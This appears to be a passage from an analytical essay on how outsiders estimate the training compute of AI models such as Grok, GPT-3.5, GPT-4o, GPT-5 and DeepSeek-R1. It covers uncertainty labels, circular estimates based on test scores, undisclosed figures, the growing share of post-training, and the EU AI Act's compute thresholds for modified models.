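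For Grok-1.5, Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the estimates for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which is √(2.9 × 10^24 × 2.96 × 10^25) = 9.26 × 10^24 FLOP. If training GPT-3.5 took 10^24 FLOP and the Grok-1 estimate fell in proportion, the estimates would drop to 1.1 × 10^24 for Grok-1 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Grok-1.5. The real effect would be smaller because GPT-3.5 is only one of Grok-1's reference points. Raising the Grok-1 estimate by 17% would move Grok-1.5 above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

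The Grok-2 figure also relies partly on GPT-4, because xAI described Grok-2's compute by comparison with GPT-4 and Grok-3. Epoch AI still labels it "Confident". Filtering the database for "Confident" records would therefore remove GPT-4 but keep an estimate that depends on it.

### The figure without its label

Epoch AI marks "Speculative" models with a small question mark on its graphs so that readers don't treat the values as precise. People who copy the numbers often omit this warning.

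*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-3.5 at 2.6 × 10^24 and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, without indicating how uncertain the figures are. A reader can't tell that OpenAI published the first figure and outsiders estimated the other two. Another appendix of the same paper gives GPT-4 as 2.8 × 10^25, a third higher.

Tilde, a European language technology company, had won 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI, a public supercomputer, to train a multilingual model. One paper describes this grant as comparable to the resources used to train GPT-3.5. The calculation multiplies the chips' peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 383 teraFLOP/s, by 7.2 billion seconds (2 million hours), which gives 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

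But this assumes 100% utilization. At 30%, the grant would provide about 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the figure for GPT-3.5. The comparison might still be right, because GPT-3.5 may have taken only about 10^24 FLOP. In that case the paper overestimates both quantities by a similar factor, and the errors cancel. The comparison was a minor point in a paper about language and safety, but a policymaker deciding how much computing time to fund would need to know about both errors.

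Even studies that allow for errors can allow too little for a model like GPT-3.5. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), for which Epoch AI's dataset was created, warns that the data are biased and probably contain mistakes. To test how errors affected its trends, it multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. That range is reasonable for well-documented models but much narrower than a "Speculative" interval. The random factors were also independent, so they tend to cancel out over many models. An error in GPT-4's figure does not cancel out in this way when it carries over to the estimates for GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and other models.

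### Using estimated compute to study test scores

Epoch AI advises researchers to remove compute estimates derived from test scores before studying how scores depend on compute. Otherwise the argument is circular, because each of these estimates adds a point close to the curve used to make it, even if the real model was far from that curve.

Suppose a study has ten models with known compute, scattered around a curve, and adds ten more whose compute was read off the same curve. The added models lie exactly on the curve, so the average squared error falls by half. Compute then appears to predict scores much better, although the researcher has learned nothing new about how compute relates to scores.

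Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method, so users can filter these cases out. On its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, at least six have estimates based on scores, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mixed estimates are harder to handle. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI combined scores with guesses about hardware, and for Mistral Large 2 it combined an MMLU score with evidence about the training cluster. Grok-1's estimate is also partly based on scores, because it depends on which models Grok-1 beat. A careful study would exclude these too, or at least check whether its result changes without them.

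### The models with no figure

Removing doubtful estimates leaves gaps, mainly among the models that forecasters care about most. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 35 had openly available weights and 27 were closed, meaning that outsiders could not download them. Costa checked which systems had a compute estimate and which had a time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

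| | Closed | Open-weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 27 | 35 | 62 |

All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones did not, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems, all of them closed, had both a compute estimate and a measured time horizon, so a forecaster can plot only those seven against each other. Costa selected the systems for this analysis and warns that they are not a census, so these proportions don't describe all AI models.

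Whether a developer publishes a model's training compute depends on its business and on the date. This violates the assumption, made by many statistical methods that drop incomplete records, that values are missing at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run grows fourfold every year for four years, a total of 256 times. If the largest run with a published figure is the largest overall at the start but only a quarter of the largest at the end, measured growth is 64 times, or about 2.8 times a year. Adding data from smaller open-weight models would make this wrong estimate look more precise.

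Missing figures can also distort the relation between compute and capability. If the developers that stop publishing also have the most efficient methods, the remaining data will understate the capability that a given amount of compute can produce. A forecaster could fill the gaps from test scores, but that would again be circular, because estimating compute from scores assumes a relation between compute and capability.

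Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) argues that missing compute figures matter little for its forecast of how many notable models will exceed a given amount of compute. In 2023, only 44 of 70 notable base models had a compute figure. But the number with figures had been growing faster than the total, at 18% a year instead of 12%, so the projections for 2030 are close, at 140 models with figures and 155 in total. That difference is small compared with the gap between Epoch AI's cautious and aggressive scenarios.

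This argument is good for the total number of models but weaker for the number above a high threshold, where it works only if the models without compute figures are spread across sizes much like the rest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a similar limitation. It fits its forecast to 296 models with compute figures from 2017 to 2023 and warns that its median estimates are probably too low, especially for models far below the frontier. The main concern in both forecasts is missing small models, while Costa's audit found the gaps among closed systems.

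Costa recommends that forecasters state how many systems have both measurements and explicitly model why the others lack them. For compute, one practical way to do this is to give each undisclosed model a wide range instead of dropping it, then check whether the forecast still holds if all the undisclosed models are near the top of their ranges at the same time.

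## Applying the reasoning to later models that may reuse a base

Developers still release models without saying whether they pretrained a new base or reused an old one. Data cutoffs, tokenizers, prices and the developer's own wording help answer this question, as they do for GPT-3.5. The compute arithmetic has become less reliable, because post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) can now take a large share of the total compute. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training adjusts its parameters to make successful answers more likely.

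### DeepSeek-R1, a case with a known base

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the base and the chip-hours of its reasoning model R1, so R1 is a useful control. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) identifies the base as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives that model 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, so by the 6ND rule its pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

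| Stage | Hours on H800 chips | Relative to V3's total |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% |
| V3: extending the context length | 119,000 | 4.3% |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | 1.5% |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. It says R1 inherited its reasoning ability from R1-Zero, so R1-Zero's hours arguably count towards R1. R1 added 5.3% to V3's chip-hours if those hours are included and 1.6% if they are not. Either way, someone who assumed that R1 had its own full pretraining run would have greatly overestimated the chip-hours DeepSeek used to make it.

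Reinforcement learning's share of operations is probably smaller than its share of chip-hours, because the chips are generating answers for much of that time, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 5% to 20%, the 147,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and R1 come to 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.8% to 3.2% of V3's pretraining compute.

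Counting operations gives a similar answer for R1-Zero. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. It capped their length at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, so the model generated at most about 210 billion tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate, six to train on, and two more to compare the model with an older copy of itself, which keeps it from drifting too far during training. Ten operations times 37 billion parameters times 210 billion tokens is 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, since few answers would have reached the cap, although attention adds proportionally more compute for long answers than it did for GPT-3.

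Outside estimates made before DeepSeek published the hours were too high. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of around $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes for V3, 147,000 hours cost about $295,000. Another estimate put R1's reasoning training at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have required every chip to run at 114% of its peak 16-bit speed in those hours.

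Two models can also depend on each other. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base, then used outputs from R1-series models to help post-train the released V3. A database that added each model's full compute to the other's would count the same pretraining run twice.

### GPT-4o

There is good evidence that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, has a new base, although OpenAI has published much less about it. The entry in *Compute-intensive models* calls it "Definitely a new model, not a GPT-4 finetune" and quotes OpenAI's statement that it "trained a single new model end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", which is more direct than anything OpenAI said about GPT-3.5. The tokenizer is also evidence of a new base, because OpenAI's tiktoken library lists a new vocabulary for GPT-4o. The entry also notes that GPT-4o cost half as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo, but this is weaker evidence, for the same reasons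 that price is a poor guide to GPT-3.5's size.

Knowing that OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a new model doesn't tell us how much compute it used. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores and labels the figure "Speculative". In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 2.2 × 10^25, almost the same as the estimate for GPT-4, so GPT-4o could have taken more or less compute than its predecessor.

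The spending analysis also shows the uncertainty in how much compute is added to a base model later. For OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which the analysis presumes were built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the range for post-training is 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. With a base of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 3.8 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Even the low end exceeds GPT-3's total training compute. For updates of GPT-4o itself, the range is 1% to 100%.

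### Why GPT-5 may have used less compute than GPT-4.5

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It says that until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways to make much more post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

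Epoch AI illustrates this with hypothetical costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the newer methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform as well. Post-training would rise from 1% to 10% of the pretraining cost, while the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the test.

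That explains how OpenAI could have used less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 to get a still better model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model requires more experiments, more compute for each experiment, and good training problems, which take time to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference about OpenAI's constraints, not a measurement of either run.

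The comparison also depends on an uncertain figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently estimated from test scores. *How to update if pre-training is dead* gets about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by assuming that 100,000 H100 chips ran for three months at 40% utilization. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own hardware evidence. Even with the smallest cluster and shortest run in its ranges, 40,000 chips for 90 days, utilization would have to be as low as 21% to match that figure.

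If P is the pretraining compute and r is post-training as a fraction of it, then:

total training compute = P × (1 + r)

Suppose GPT-5's pretraining took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. If r is 10%, the total is 4.2 × 10^25. GPT-5 would exceed the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 once r passed 68%. To exceed the higher estimate, which is based on hardware, its post-training would have to be almost seven times as large as its pretraining. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore fairly safe if the higher estimate is right, but much less safe if the lower one is right.

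Post-training compute could have quickly passed 68% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. GPT-5 came out eleven months after September 2024. The argument that GPT-5 used less compute holds only if OpenAI scaled post-training much more slowly than that or started from a smaller base.

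### Did GPT-5 have a new base?

The name "GPT-5" is even less helpful than "GPT-3.5". Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. Before GPT-5's release, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* predicted that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new base of similar size, with more post-training, for a total of about 10^27 FLOP. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, this estimate was at least three times too high, and perhaps more than fifteen times.

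OpenAI's chip supply gives a reason to doubt an estimate of 10^27 FLOP, which a forecaster could have reached by extending the roughly 100-fold growth in training compute between earlier GPT generations. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work at the start of 2025. Chip counts are useful for ruling out very large runs even when outsiders don't know the details of the actual run.

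The data cutoff is the best public clue to GPT-5's base. *GPT 5*, a page on an individual's website, gives it as September 2024, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. OpenAI must therefore have trained GPT-5 on text that didn't exist when it trained the original GPT-4o. The date also fits poorly with a reused GPT-4.5 base, because Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

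As with GPT-3.5, GPT-5's later training-data cutoff makes light fine-tuning of an older base unlikely but leaves continued pretraining possible. The tokenizer doesn't help settle the question, since tiktoken lists the same vocabulary for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o. Forum commenters have tended to favour a new base, about the size of the one behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. But they disagree about whether GPT-4.1, released between GPT-4o and GPT-5, had a new base. GPT-5 seems more likely than not to have a new base, though the evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o.

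Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but there is no public compute figure to test the prediction against. You's forecast in Transformer was that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

### When post-training doubles the total

Researchers could ignore fine-tuning when estimating the training compute of 2022 models because it added at most a few percent. They can still ignore it for R1, but doing so would make the estimate far too low for a model trained with R1's methods on a much larger scale. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* points out that reinforcement learning initially used so little compute that developers could increase it 10 or 100 times before doubling the total.

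Suppose DeepSeek had continued reinforcement learning on V3 until that stage had used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as pretraining. At ten operations per active parameter per token, that is about 8.9 trillion generated tokens. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the model would have to produce about 890 million answers, roughly 170 times as many as R1-Zero did. The true total training compute would be 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

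An outsider who knew V3's size and pretraining data, and treated the rest as negligible, would get half of that. An outsider who knew the chip-hours would get far too many operations by applying V3's pretraining utilization, which works out at about 35% of the 16-bit peak, to every hour. At 10% utilization, the reinforcement learning would take about 9.2 million chip-hours, compared with 2.7 million for pretraining.

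| Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Relative to the true total |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND rule, pretraining tokens only | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.5 times |
| Each stage counted separately | 6.6 × 10^24 | correct |
| All chip-hours at 35% utilization | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.2 times |

The two shortcuts give estimates that differ by a factor of 4.5, although both start from accurate data. An accurate total requires the chip-hours and utilization of each stage, or the number of tokens the model generated and trained on after pretraining. Developers of closed models rarely publish any of these figures.

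The argument that a large compute total implies a large new pretraining run still holds for GPT-3.5, but heavy post-training also weakens it for later models. In the example above, the total is twice V3's pretraining compute, even though the base is the same.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that a good test score is a poor guide to how much reasoning training a model had. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and mathematics questions without using much more training compute. The compute used for reasoning training also varies widely among documented models. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, Nvidia used about 10^23 FLOP for the reasoning phase of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, while Microsoft used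 less than 10^20 for Phi-4-reasoning.

Both companies relied heavily on text generated by other AI systems, which makes training compute harder to define. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model benefits from compute that its own training run doesn't include. Epoch AI leaves open whether the large model's training compute should count towards the small model's total. Including all of it would make the total look enormous for almost any model trained on such data, but leaving it out would make the small model's methods look more efficient than they are.

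### Whether developers document the base

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by stating what each model derives from. To check how often they do, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria about pretraining. It also made 24 comparisons between successive releases in ten of the families. Documentation got worse in 11 comparisons, got better in six and stayed level in seven. Across all the comparisons, criteria went from met to unmet 38 times and from unmet to met 28 times.

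Only 17 of the 41 releases met the criterion for disclosing which models they derive from. A developer could also meet it by stating that a model derives from no other, a statement that is missing for GPT-3.5. Only two met the criterion for final training compute. That criterion is strict. Llama 3.1 failed it even though Meta published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because Meta didn't explain how it had measured or estimated that number.

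Islam and Zaman credited information from an earlier release only if the developer said that it still applied, so a shared family name wasn't enough. The same rule is sensible for compute estimates, because GPT-3's parameter count applies to GPT-3.5 only if OpenAI kept the same network. Their rule also means that some of the 38 losses may reflect unchanged practices that a developer didn't describe again.

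The study covers only models with publicly available weights, so it doesn't measure disclosure for GPT-4o or GPT-5. But it shows that even developers who release weights often leave their models' ancestry unclear.

### Modified models under EU rules

In the European Union, a company's legal duties can depend on how much compute it adds to an existing model. Epoch AI doesn't list fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B separately among models above 10^25 FLOP. It cited early discussions suggesting that EU regulation would take a similar approach unless a version "significantly" changed the model's risk.

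Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model, with the duties that follow, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this threshold indicative. When a developer keeps training its own model, the result counts as the same model under the guidelines, and the added compute goes into its cumulative total. The AI Act includes synthetic data generation in that total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning.

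For a base like DeepSeek-V3, a third of the training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company that repeated R1's training would use far less than this, while one that doubled the base model's compute would be well above it. A third of GPT-3's compute is 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train it on 100 billion more tokens. OpenAI used that much code to train the original Codex models, so an outside company that trained GPT-3 the same way would have been almost exactly at the one-third threshold.

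A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute has to use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original counts as a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knew this could add up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, compared with only 3.3 × 10^24 for a company that didn't.
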